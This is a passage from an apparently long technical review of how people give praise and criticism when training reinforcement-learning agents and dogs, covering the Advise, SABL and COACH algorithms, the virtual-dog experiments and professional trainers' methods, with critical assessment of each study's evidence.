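People did not adapt when a dog exploited the rewards for steps along the path. They reduced those rewards no more than they did for a dog that did not exploit them. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly larger rewards to the planners, which were the best at exploiting rewards. People also failed to adapt when the algorithms made no random moves, and when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. In general, people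 were worse at training the algorithms that were better at maximising reward.

This is strong evidence that people do not design their feedback as an incentive scheme, but weaker evidence that they are sending messages. Someone who watched the dog circle may not have realised why it did so, and had at most 100 steps to find out. The experiments also do not distinguish messages from fixed scores. As Ho and colleagues noted in 2015, a learner that treats feedback as messages can differ from one that maximises reward only if the reward maximiser takes future feedback into account. TAMER, which does not, was not among the six algorithms.

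### Advise

Griffith and colleagues had built an algorithm that treats feedback as evidence some years before these experiments. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, called it Advise. Despite the title, it does not involve shaping in the animal trainer's sense. A person labels an action "right" or "wrong", and Advise assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

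$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C$ at 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. If only one action in each situation can be right, a "wrong" for one action is also evidence for the others, and the probability of choosing action $a$ becomes

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

In Advise, the agent learns from the game's score as well as from the person's labels. It uses each source to estimate how likely each action is to be the best, then multiplies the two sets of probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, and the labels favour the first by 0.8 to 0.2 while experience of the game favours the second by 0.7 to 0.3. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the agent chooses the first action 63 per cent of the time. As the agent becomes surer of what it has learned from the game, the labels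 affect its choices less.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They measured how much more reward an agent earned than one with no teacher, as a share of the maximum possible. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Converting the labels to numbers and adding them to the game's reward gained only 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher was right just 55 per cent of the time, adding the labels to the reward made the Pac-Man agent do worse than one with no teacher, at −0.47, while Advise made no difference.

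That comparison favoured Advise. The researchers gave it the true value of $C$ but kept the other methods at settings chosen for a perfect teacher, and the simulated teacher produced its labels in just the way Advise assumes people do. With a teacher that labelled half the moves and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise did slightly worse than added reward in Pac-Man and better in Frogger.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested policy shaping with 26 people, who labelled the moves in videos of Pac-Man. Agents trained with their labels averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 for agents trained with a simulated teacher's labels and 426 and 354 for agents without labels. According to the researchers, people did better than the simulated teacher because it knew only one winning strategy and marked departures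 from it as wrong, whereas people could approve of several. The videos showed games the researchers had played themselves, so the experiment could not measure how people's labels change as a learner improves.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several teachers of unknown reliability. It estimates a separate $C$ for each teacher, and if a teacher's $C$ falls below one half, a "right" from them counts against the action. After each episode, the teachers label only the moves about which the algorithm is least certain. Agents learned faster in most of the tasks, which included three games and the control of blood glucose in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They also beat the baselines on the glucose task. A program again supplied the feedback.

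### What silence means

Cederborg and colleagues found that people gave no label to 30 per cent of the moves. Advise skips these moves, as TAMER does, whereas Cobot counted silence as zero. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, point out that a zero is hard to use because the learner might keep the action, since 0 is better than −1, or drop it, since another action might have earned +1. They also point out that if "ok" is worth +1, nothing determines whether "good" should be worth +3 or +17.

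The meaning of silence depends on the trainer. Many dog trainers give treats for correct responses and ignore incorrect ones, so their silence implies a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence implies approval. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built an algorithm that accounts for this difference, called "strategy-aware Bayesian learning" (SABL).

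SABL describes a trainer by three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, and stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ after an action that seems correct and $\mu^-$ after one that seems wrong. The table gives the formula for each response and its value when $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$.

| Trainer's response | Probability after a correct action | Probability after a wrong action |
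|---|---|---|
| Reward | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ = 0.855 | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$ = 0.045 |
| Punishment | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^-)$ = 0.005 | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ = 0.095 |
| Silence | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ = 0.14 | $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ = 0.86 |

This trainer is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a correct one. A reward is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, so two silences outweigh one reward. If a dog can run in four directions and has no idea which is right, one silence after it runs left cuts the probability that left is correct from 0.25 to about 0.05. The two silence probabilities swap for a trainer who punishes mistakes and ignores successes. Silence carries no information if the trainer is equally likely to stay silent in both cases.

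SABL must be given the trainer's habits in advance, while a second version, I-SABL, infers them during training. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown which action is right in some situations, I-SABL can estimate how often the trainer stayed silent there after right and wrong actions, and use this to interpret silence in other situations.

Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog had to run towards the correct side. The dog was controlled by either SABL or one of two comparison learners, which counted a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One of these two ignored silence and the other counted it as zero. The dog learned the right response to all 12 positions in 53 per cent of sessions with SABL, but in only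 17 and 19 per cent with the averaging learners.

SABL's treatment of silence cannot explain this gap, because SABL ignored silence in this study, on the assumption that trainers were equally silent after right and wrong actions. The way the algorithms recover from trainers' mistakes may explain some of it. The researchers estimated that about 8.5 per cent of the volunteers' explicit signals were wrong. If a trainer punishes the right action once by accident and a wrong action five times, both average −1, so an averaging learner rates them equally, while SABL counts the five punishments as much stronger evidence against the wrong action. SABL also used only the last signal after each action, which let trainers correct a slip, whereas the averaging learners added up all the signals.

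A second study gives better evidence about silence. The dog learned all 12 responses in 50 per cent of sessions with I-SABL and in 23 per cent with the version of SABL that ignored silence. I-SABL probably helps less with people who respond to almost everything. In 125 of the 227 sessions across the two studies, trainers usually rewarded correct moves and left most wrong ones unpunished. However, Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of the volunteers through dog-training groups, and most online workers in their later studies used both reward and punishment.

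Misreading silence can be worse than ignoring it. Loftin and colleagues simulated a trainer who mostly rewarded, on a larger grid with 192 possible target policies. I-SABL identified the right policy after 69 steps on average. SABL needed 153 steps when it ignored silence, and it failed in most runs when it treated silence as approval. I-SABL can also misread silence, because it assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same for the whole session, and some volunteers changed theirs. If a trainer who has relied on treats stops giving them once the dog is reliable, I-SABL will treat the silence as criticism.

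The instructions people receive also affect how useful their feedback is. When Cederborg and colleagues told 13 participants that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, agents using their labels averaged scores of 447 and 371, little better than with the simulated teacher. Agents using labels from the 13 people told that silence meant criticism averaged 459 and 410, close to the scores with labels from people told nothing about silence.

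### Real dogs and professional trainers

If owners reward real dogs as these volunteers rewarded cartoon ones, and real dogs maximise reward, many dogs should walk in circles to earn more of it. Ho and colleagues conclude that either people are completely ineffective at teaching with reward, or dogs and children take feedback as communication. They think the second explanation is likely because people so easily taught the learners that treated feedback as a message. They also cite findings that dogs, unlike wolves, are sensitive to signs of communicative intent such as eye contact. But they did not test real dogs or children, and they leave open whether parents create reward cycles that their children learn to exploit.

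A real dog could also fail to exploit the cycle for simpler reasons. Unlike the cartoon dog, it gets tired and wants things other than feedback. If the effort of each step subtracts 0.2 from the reward, the six-step lap is worth 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, while the direct route is worth 2 − 0.8, or 1.2. A dog has even less reason to circle if it wants to go indoors, has eaten enough treats, or gives little weight to a reward several steps away. A dog that walks straight to the house may therefore be maximising reward.

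Feedback can be a message and an incentive at once. Ho and colleagues accept that people may often mix the two. They also note that a reward can signal "correct" only because it is already pleasant, since if the signals were arbitrary, a shock could mean "correct" just as easily.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to professional animal trainers. All of Ho and colleagues' participants were online workers. The researchers asked some of them about experience with dogs but did not report whether it made a difference. Such experience could matter a great deal, because trainers normally remove positive reward cycles as part of their technique. In the yard, a trainer who raised the criterion as Skinner did would stop rewarding the early steps once the dog had mastered them and eventually reward only entry to the house, leaving no cycle to exploit.

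Loftin and colleagues recruited people with dog-training experience, who were more likely to reward correct moves and ignore wrong ones. But their task could not produce a reward cycle, because the dog's move did not affect where the next rat appeared. Neither team tested professional trainers with a learner that could exploit their praise.

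## The view that feedback measures improvement on current behaviour

If feedback measures improvement, a trainer compares each action with what the learner usually does. Praise then means "better than usual" and criticism means "worse than usual", so the same action can earn praise for a badly behaved dog and criticism for a well-behaved one. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls this model "policy-dependent" and fixed evaluation "policy-independent".

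MacGlashan and colleagues argued for policy-dependent feedback in 2017. Earlier studies, including the one with Cobot, had found that people give less feedback as training goes on. This could be because the learner has less left to improve, so there is less to praise, but MacGlashan and colleagues accept that tiredness could also explain the decline.

### Three habits of animal trainers

The argument starts from behaviour analysis, the field that grew out of Skinner's work. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers who study it learn to fade the reward for an action as the learner comes to do it reliably, and to scale feedback to the size of the change in behaviour. They also learn to reward a middling action while it is an improvement, and to punish it once the learner can do better.

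MacGlashan and colleagues call these habits diminishing returns, differential feedback and policy shaping. The paper that introduced Advise uses "policy shaping" in a different sense. Here the term means something close to what animal trainers call shaping, although Skinner's trainer stopped rewarding the early glance at the cupboard and did not punish it.

All three habits have practical uses. A trainer who fades rewards has less to do as the lesson goes on, and never has to declare that training is over and performance has begun. A trainer who gives larger rewards for larger changes can show the learner which parts of the behaviour matter most. Rewarding a middling action points the learner toward the right one when it would rarely find it by itself.

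### The advantage as a model of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the advantage changes in all three of these ways. Suppose that a dog can wander off, edge towards the cupboard or walk straight up to it, and that these actions have values ($Q$) of 0, 5 and 10. A beginner chooses them with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the value of its situation is

$$V = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 10 = 0.75$$

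A skilled dog chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, which gives a value of 9.25. Subtracting these values from each $Q$ gives the advantages.

| Action | Value | Advantage for the beginner | Advantage for the skilled dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wander off | 0 | −0.75 | −9.25 |
| Edge closer | 5 | +4.25 | −4.25 |
| Walk straight up | 10 | +9.25 | +0.75 |

Trainers praise a beginner dog for edging closer, but they scold the dog for it once its average passes 5. The reward for walking straight up falls from 9.25 for the beginner to 0.75 for the skilled dog, and it reaches zero if the dog always walks straight up. For the beginner, walking straight up earns about twice as much as edging closer, so the feedback also matches the size of the improvement.

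When a policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage exactly would never praise a learner with such a policy, so the learner could not collect praise by walking in circles.

The example keeps the three values constant. In a real lesson they would change as well, because the value of walking up to the cupboard depends on what the dog does when it gets there.

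### The COACH update

MacGlashan and colleagues built this model into an algorithm called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It starts from a standard result about policies that a program can adjust through a set of numbers, $\theta$. If $\rho$ is the total discounted reward the policy can expect from the start, the direction in which to change $\theta$ to raise $\rho$ fastest is

$$\nabla_{\theta}\, \rho = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla_{\theta}\, \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

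The weight $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Following the formula makes each action more probable in proportion to its value.

A program cannot add up every state and action, but it can estimate the sum from the states it visits and the actions it takes. Because it takes some actions more often than others, it has to divide by the probability of the action to compensate. The update after one step is then

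$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\, Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$$

Subtracting any amount $v(s)$ that is the same for every action in a state leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities always add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \nabla_{\theta}\, \pi(a \mid s)\, v(s) = v(s)\, \nabla_{\theta} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\, \nabla_{\theta}\, 1 = 0$$

If $v(s)$ is the value of the state, what remains is the advantage. An ordinary actor-critic estimates the advantage with the error $\delta$ from its critic. COACH has no critic and puts the person's feedback, $f$, in the same place:

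$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\, f_{t+1}$$

Suppose the beginner edges closer and its trainer gives feedback of 4.25. If the program stores one preference number for each action, turns these into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, and uses a step size of 0.1, the probability of edging closer rises from 5 to about 10 per cent. The probability of wandering off falls from 90 to about 83 per cent. Silence counts as zero feedback and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any positive feedback makes the action more probable, so a small reward cannot cause the forgetting that affected TAMER.

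The convergence result depends on a condition about the trainer. On average, the feedback must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{t+1}] = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - v(s_t)$$

If feedback does measure improvement on current behaviour, and the program visits states and picks actions in the proportions the formula requires, COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This holds even if the trainer is too strict or too lenient, as long as the error is the same for every action in a given state. For example, a trainer who thinks the beginner's average is 7 rather than 0.75 would rate the three actions −7, −2 and +3. The average update would be the same, though individual updates would vary more.

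The trainer has to judge correctly how much better or worse one action is than another, given how this learner will behave afterwards. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could do this exactly only by seeing the learner's policy, and in practice has to guess it from what the learner does. The proof therefore shows what COACH would achieve with suitable feedback, but not whether people give such feedback.

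*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) identifies a fault in the COACH algorithm itself. COACH gives an update at the tenth step the same weight as one at the start, whereas with a discount factor of 0.9 the formula would give it a weight of only 0.35. COACH can therefore settle on a policy that is too far-sighted for the task. The paper's version, E-COACH, adds the missing discount and credits each signal to every earlier action in the session.

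Shah and colleagues proved that, with a consistent trainer, E-COACH converges under three kinds of feedback: the task's own reward, the advantage, and a score of 1 for a correct action or 0 for a wrong one. Crediting earlier actions with later feedback is necessary when the feedback is the task's reward, because an action's value includes the rewards that come later. It does no harm when the feedback is the advantage, because later advantages average to zero.

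The proof for simple right-or-wrong feedback assumes that a learner following the target policy receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. This assumption fails in Ho and colleagues' yard, where the session ends when the dog enters the house. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route would be worth 3.44 and endless laps through the garden 7.04, so the positive reward cycle would reappear.

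### COACH in simulation and on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated grid of eight by five tiles. The goal gave a reward of 5, and each of the six tiles directly between the start and the goal gave a reward of −1, so the learner had to go around them. A program supplied the feedback in one of three forms, and the researchers ran each combination of learner and feedback 99 times.

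When the feedback was the task's own reward, Q-learning did best. TAMER could fail to learn, and COACH did poorly unless it also credited earlier actions. When the program rated each action by a fixed standard, Q-learning fell into positive reward cycles, while TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best. TAMER did very badly at first, and in 29 per cent of its runs, none of its 100 attempts reached the goal within 1,000 steps. Q-learning still did badly after 100 attempts in 14 per cent of runs.

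With fixed ratings, COACH performed almost as well as TAMER, which makes it a safer choice for a designer who does not know how people will respond. For the same reason, success with COACH is not evidence that a trainer's feedback was policy-dependent.

The robot test used a TurtleBot, the wheeled robot on which MacGlashan and colleagues had shown TAMER's forgetting. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose one of five actions (forward, backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing) based on camera features that the trainer could not see. The trainer sent +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH kept a fading record of recent actions, known as an eligibility trace, so that one signal could reward several of them. A separate setting allowed for the trainer's reaction time. An action's credit halved about every half second for +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so one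 +4 press could reward almost everything the robot had done in the session.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result:

- going towards a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a far one
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
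- going to the cylinder

The trainer taught the last of these by luring, which means teaching an animal to follow an object and then using the object to guide it through something harder. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. To teach it to alternate, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when close, then taught the same with the cylinder, and finally put out both objects.

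TAMER learned the three behaviours that involved only the ball and failed to learn the other two. It could not learn from the lure because it does not credit a long series of actions. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately faded rewards and varied their size, so the comparison favoured COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues present the results as qualitative, and their convergence argument does not directly cover the variant of the update they used on the robot. The study shows that a knowledgeable trainer can quickly train a robot with animal-training techniques, but someone who has never seen the algorithm might do much worse.

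### Deep COACH and later work

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to a neural network whose only input was the pixels of the video game Minecraft. As with Deep TAMER, part of the network first learned to compress images without any feedback. The agent then learned either to walk to a gold block or to patrol the walls clockwise. Two of the researchers trained the agent in 10 to 15 minutes, using fewer than 100 feedback signals.

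Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block reliably, while the original COACH, given the same compressed images, did not. On the patrol task, Deep COACH circled steadily, but Deep TAMER kept stopping. Deep COACH had brief lapses but usually recovered after a few updates, whereas Deep TAMER's forgetting became irreversible in some runs.

Much of the design is meant to keep the trainer from losing patience. A penalty keeps the policy from putting too much probability on any one action, so a few signals are enough to visibly change what the agent does. The agent also always takes its most probable action, because an agent that acts at random is hard to judge. Arumugam and colleagues limited the signals to −1, 0 and 1, so trainers could not scale their feedback to the size of the change.

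To get more from each signal, Deep COACH stores it with up to ten of the preceding steps and replays it later. This can be a problem when feedback depends on the policy, because praise that was right for a beginner may be wrong for an expert. Arumugam and colleagues correct for the change in policy by multiplying each stored step by the ratio of the action's present probability to its probability at the time. But in the worked example, the probability of edging closer is 0.05 for both the beginner and the skilled dog, so the ratio is 1. Early praise for edging closer would therefore keep its full weight after the advantage had dropped to −4.25.

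Arumugam and colleagues observed that feedback declined as the agent improved, and they describe the feedback as policy-dependent. But most of the early signals were negative, and a trainer with a fixed standard would also scold less once the agent made fewer mistakes. The decline in praise after the agent had mastered the patrol is better evidence of policy dependence, but it comes from trainers who knew what the algorithm expected.

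*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative feedback" for a different signal, a correction such as "more to the left" that compares the ideal action with the one just taken. A network learns to predict these corrections and then adjusts the agent's actions during training. This method needed a fifth as many labels as right-or-wrong feedback in simulated billiards, and nearly ten times fewer when a four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal. Programs gave nearly all the labels, but a person supplied them for a final test on a real robot.

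A correction of this kind can stay valid as the learner improves. If the robot should have gone further left from a certain spot, that is true whether or not it usually does. Schiavi and colleagues can therefore fit a single model to the situation and the action, as TAMER does.

### The virtual-dog experiment

An online experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues provides the direct evidence that people's feedback depends on the learner's policy. Participants had to train a cartoon dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They learned beforehand that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each kind of behaviour.

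A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but began with a step to the left, which made its route longer than necessary. A good dog took the shortest route around them. After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for an electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero.

Each dog made three trips, following a script that the feedback did not change. On the first two trips, it behaved according to its label, and on the third, every dog behaved like an alright dog. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings for the first step of the third trip, which was the same step from the same tile in all three groups.

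| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog improves) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright (the dog stays the same) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good (the dog gets worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

All three results differed significantly from zero, although the positive one only just did. Its mean is far below its median, so the lower half of that group's ratings for the step must have averaged below zero. Ratings for the improving dog differed significantly from those for each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

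These results are strong evidence against a fixed evaluation. If people had a fixed score for that step, they would have rated it about the same whatever the dog had done before. Careless rating would not make one group's average positive and the other groups' averages negative.

The advantage fits the ratings less well. If the first steps of the bad, alright and good dogs are worth 0, 5 and 10, and each dog always takes the same step, those values are also the dogs' averages. The step to the left, worth 5, therefore has an advantage of +5 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −5 for the good dog. The alright dog should then have received neutral feedback, but it got the harshest mean rating, −18.3.

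Stretching the scale does not explain the ratings, because zero would stay zero. Making everyone equally stricter does not explain them either, because if 0 becomes −18.3 and +5 becomes +9.8, then −5 should become −46.4, but the mean for the dog that got worse was only −10.8.

The theory does better if the trainer compares each action with a standard slightly above the dog's usual level, as an animal trainer might when about to raise the criterion. The unchanged dog then falls short and is scolded. This version still predicts the harshest ratings for the dog that got worse, but the last two groups differed so little that the data do not rule it out. It also satisfies COACH's convergence condition, because $v(s)$ can be any standard that applies equally to every action in a state.

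Some simpler explanations do not require people to estimate a policy. Participants with an alright dog had already watched it take the same detour twice and ignore their ratings, so some may have scolded harder out of frustration. After two walks through the green tiles, any dog that avoided them might have looked clever by contrast. The labels could also have changed the ratings directly, as a teacher may mark a pupil gently after hearing the pupil is weak. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the dog's behaviour because every dog behaved as its label described on the first two trips.

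The ratings also cover only one step on the third trip, so they can't be used to tell how feedback changes over a long lesson. Ho and colleagues found that over such a lesson, rewards for correct steps shrank but stayed positive. This fits the general idea that feedback depends on the learner's current policy better than it fits the claim that feedback exactly equals the advantage.

### What people believe about the learner

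Five years before the virtual-dog experiment, Knox, Glass and colleagues varied what trainers believed about the agent they were rating (*How humans teach agents*, 2012). University students watched a TAMER agent learn Tetris and rated its moves from −4 to 4. One group of 27 knew that the agent was learning from them, while another group of 30 thought they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent.

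The two groups gave feedback equally often and produced equally good agents. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by a factor of 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for the agents' play. This contradicted the researchers' main hypothesis, that students who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the agent seemed to play reasonably well.

If people fade or scale their feedback as a deliberate teaching technique, they have no reason to do so for a recording. The result therefore counts against the idea that lay people adjust how often they respond as a teaching strategy. It is little evidence against policy dependence itself, because both groups watched an agent improve and could have judged its progress in the same way. Knox and colleagues also did not compare how people rated the same move early and late in training.

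Their second experiment varied how well the agent behaved. In one group, the agent always made the move it predicted the trainer would rate highest. In another, it chose worse moves when the trainer's feedback became less frequent. In a third, it also made worse moves, but on a schedule copied from someone else's session. If people respond to changes in performance, a sudden run of bad moves should provoke more feedback.

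Across all 79 students, misbehaviour by the agent did not significantly increase feedback, and the agents that misbehaved also learned less. Knox and colleagues then looked only at students who had trained their agents well, since a deliberately bad move stands out only if the agent normally plays well. In this subset, the 10 students whose agents reacted to their silence gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 whose agents always chose their best move, a marginally significant difference. The researchers conclude that misbehaviour can keep a trainer engaged, but 26 people selected after the fact are weak evidence for this.

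The exact advantage is also hard to reconcile with the feedback given to agents that always made their best move. Such an agent always follows its current policy, so each of its moves has an advantage of exactly zero. The students still rated these moves, and their praise outweighed their criticism in every group in both experiments. They must have been comparing the agent with something other than its current policy, perhaps how it had played a few minutes earlier or how a beginner would play.

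### How well people judge a learner

A trainer who measures improvement needs to judge what the learner can already do. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied how people make this judgement in *Can you see how I learn?*. After interviewing nine people, they had 34 others watch videos of two simulated robots. One robot learned to clean a room without breaking the furniture, and the other learned to push a box of medicine across a table. The observers saw clips from the early, middle and late stages of training and estimated how much of the task each robot had learned.

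These estimates closely followed the robots' actual progress. People noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the other one did better later. Ho and colleagues' participants had also tracked their dog's ability well. Lay people can evidently tell roughly how good a learner is, at least in simple tasks.

For COACH, though, judging the learner's general level matters less than judging what it will do after a particular action, because only mistakes about the general level cancel out on average. Hilpert and colleagues' observers were less reliable on theCOACH-relevant judgement. Their most common type of explanation for the robots' decisions was that the robots acted on expected outcomes, often by planning or weighing them, although neither algorithm plans ahead. In the interviews, people also inferred that an agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although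 its reward did not include safety. A trainer who wrongly believes that a robot has a plan may reward a step that the robot cannot follow up.

Every robot in these videos also improved, so the study could not show whether people notice when a learner gets worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid of coloured balls and lava. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections, and this policy was sometimes worse than the old one. Most participants had to choose between the old and new policies over five rounds.

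Solomon and colleagues told these participants that an update could do harm, but they still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They judged significantly better when they saw the old and new policies side by side in a situation chosen to make the policies' scores differ as much as possible. This helped most when the agent had got worse. A trainer normally sees only the current policy, in whatever situation comes up, and may therefore raise the standard for a learner that has not improved.

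Hilpert and colleagues' observers gave no feedback, and Solomon and colleagues' participants gave corrections rather than praise. Neither study shows whether a person's estimate of the learner's ability changes how they rate a given action.

### Replications and later evidence

By 2024, researchers were citing policy dependence as a general property of feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists "model dependency" as an attribute of feedback and states that people adapt their feedback to the policy they observe. No direct replication of the virtual-dog experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. Arumugam and colleagues left to future work a comparison of Deep COACH and Deep TAMER in which untrained users give the feedback.

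The closest thing to a large later test is Ji and Chen's finding that people's ratings were inconsistent. The agent's progress could explain this inconsistency, but erratic rating could explain it equally well.

A better test would leave out the labels, let people discover the dog's ability by watching it, and have them rate the same step at several points in a longer lesson. It would also need a group whose dog never improved, to separate the effect of the dog's progress from that of boredom or frustration.

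## Do professional trainers give reward differently from lay people?

Students, online workers and the researchers supplied nearly all the human feedback in the experiments described so far. Animal training shows what these people could achieve, but only if they give reward roughly as professional trainers do, or can learn to.

### What professionals recommend

In *The Top 10 Behaviors of Expert Animal Trainers*, Steve Martin draws on more than 40 years of training animals to list what a zoo manager could look for when judging a trainer. Experts set clear criteria, sound the marker the instant the animal meets the criterion, and keep the rate of reward high. They read the animal's posture throughout and adjust to it, sometimes by moving a hand back an inch. They also change their plans, for example by accepting an animal's right leg when they had planned on the left and either would do.

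Experts seldom punish. Martin follows a ranking by Susan Friedman in which trainers first attend to the animal's health and surroundings, then try positive reinforcement, and turn to positive punishment last. He doesn't think anyone can avoid aversive methods altogether, and gives the example of putting a leash on a dog to keep it from running across a road. But he discourages even the "time out", in which the trainer picks up the food and walks away, because the animal doesn't learn from it what to do instead.

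A punishment can convey little information. In Loftin and colleagues' experiments, a virtual dog could run in four directions. A reliable reward identifies the right direction, while a reliable punishment rules out only one and raises the chance that each of the others is right from a quarter to a third.

Martin's advice conflicts with part of MacGlashan and colleagues' account of animal training. They say trainers punish a mediocre action once the learner can do better. A trainer who followed Martin would withhold the reward instead, and COACH would learn nothing from that.

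Martin's experts also use reward to keep an animal engaged until the session ends. When its attention wanders, they give more frequent, larger or better rewards. The same response can therefore earn a bigger treat because the animal is getting bored. Such a treat is hard to interpret as a fixed score, a message about the right behaviour or a judgement of improvement, because the response is no better or more correct than before. A program does not get bored, so a professional training one would have no reason to do this, though they might out of habit.

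Martin recommends *Don't Shoot the Dog*, a book by the former dolphin trainer Karen Pryor, but warns that reading it does not make someone a skilled trainer. Pryor is best known for promoting the clicker, though Martin usually just says "good". *Training pet dogs for eye-tracking and awake fMRI* reports that she values the clicker for its "split-second precision", but that dogs trained with one have learned no faster than dogs trained with a spoken word or with food alone. In *Comparing trainers' reports of clicker use to the use of clickers*, Feng, Howell and Bennett also report that tests in applied settings have mostly failed to reproduce the benefit seen in laboratory animals, and suggest that differences in method may explain the conflict. So professionals' confidence in a technique is not enough to show that it works, or that a designer should build an algorithm around it.

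### Where professionals disagree

DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, interviewed 35 American trainers found through the directories of three professional organisations. Seventeen were reward-based trainers, who avoid positive punishment and negative reinforcement. The other 18 used mixed methods, which include both.

Both groups used positive reinforcement more than anything else and watched for signs of distress such as lip licking, yawning or freezing. Both also condemned hitting dogs and the "alpha roll", in which a trainer forces a dog onto its back.

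The trainers disagreed about punishment. The mixed-methods trainers rated positive punishment as effective as positive reinforcement, and significantly more effective than the reward-based trainers rated it. Some used corrections only as a last resort, while others used them routinely to speed up training and make the lesson clearer. One argued that no food reward can compete with a dog's urge to chase prey, and that an electronic collar makes a command more reliable at such moments. A reward-based trainer preferred to put the dog on a 50-foot leash. About a third of the reward-based trainers accepted that an emergency, such as a dog fight, could justify an aversive method.

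A trainer's silence is weaker evidence of a mistake if the trainer routinely corrects mistakes, so an algorithm that has to interpret silence would need to account for which kind of professional is training it.

The interviews record what trainers said they do, and nobody checked this against their training sessions. The interviews also can't show how common each approach is, because DeLeeuw and Williams looked for people who used aversive methods or had once done so. Fourteen of the 17 reward-based trainers had given up aversive methods, many after seeing dogs become frightened or shut down.

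A trainer's credentials do not reliably show which methods the trainer uses. All 17 reward-based trainers held a certificate from an independent body, but so did seven of the mixed-methods trainers. Eight others in the mixed-methods group had a certificate from a vocational school, and three had none. *A Survey of the Professional Characteristics and Views of Dog Trainers*, by Cavalli and Fenwick, is based on valid responses from 706 trainers in Canada. Of these, 65 per cent had completed a structured programme and 33 per cent had taught themselves. Together, the 706 trainers held qualifications from 138 programmes and 39 examinations, and they used more than 80 terms to describe their methods.

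Individual trainers also get different results from their animals. In *Training Reduces Stress in Human-Socialised Wolves*, the trainer's identity explained 22.8 per cent of the variation in how dogs and wolves performed and about 17 per cent of that in how quickly they responded. These differences could come from how the trainers gave reward or from something else, such as how well the animals knew them. Either way, comparing one professional with one novice would provide only weak evidence about professionals in general.

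### Dog-training experience and virtual dogs

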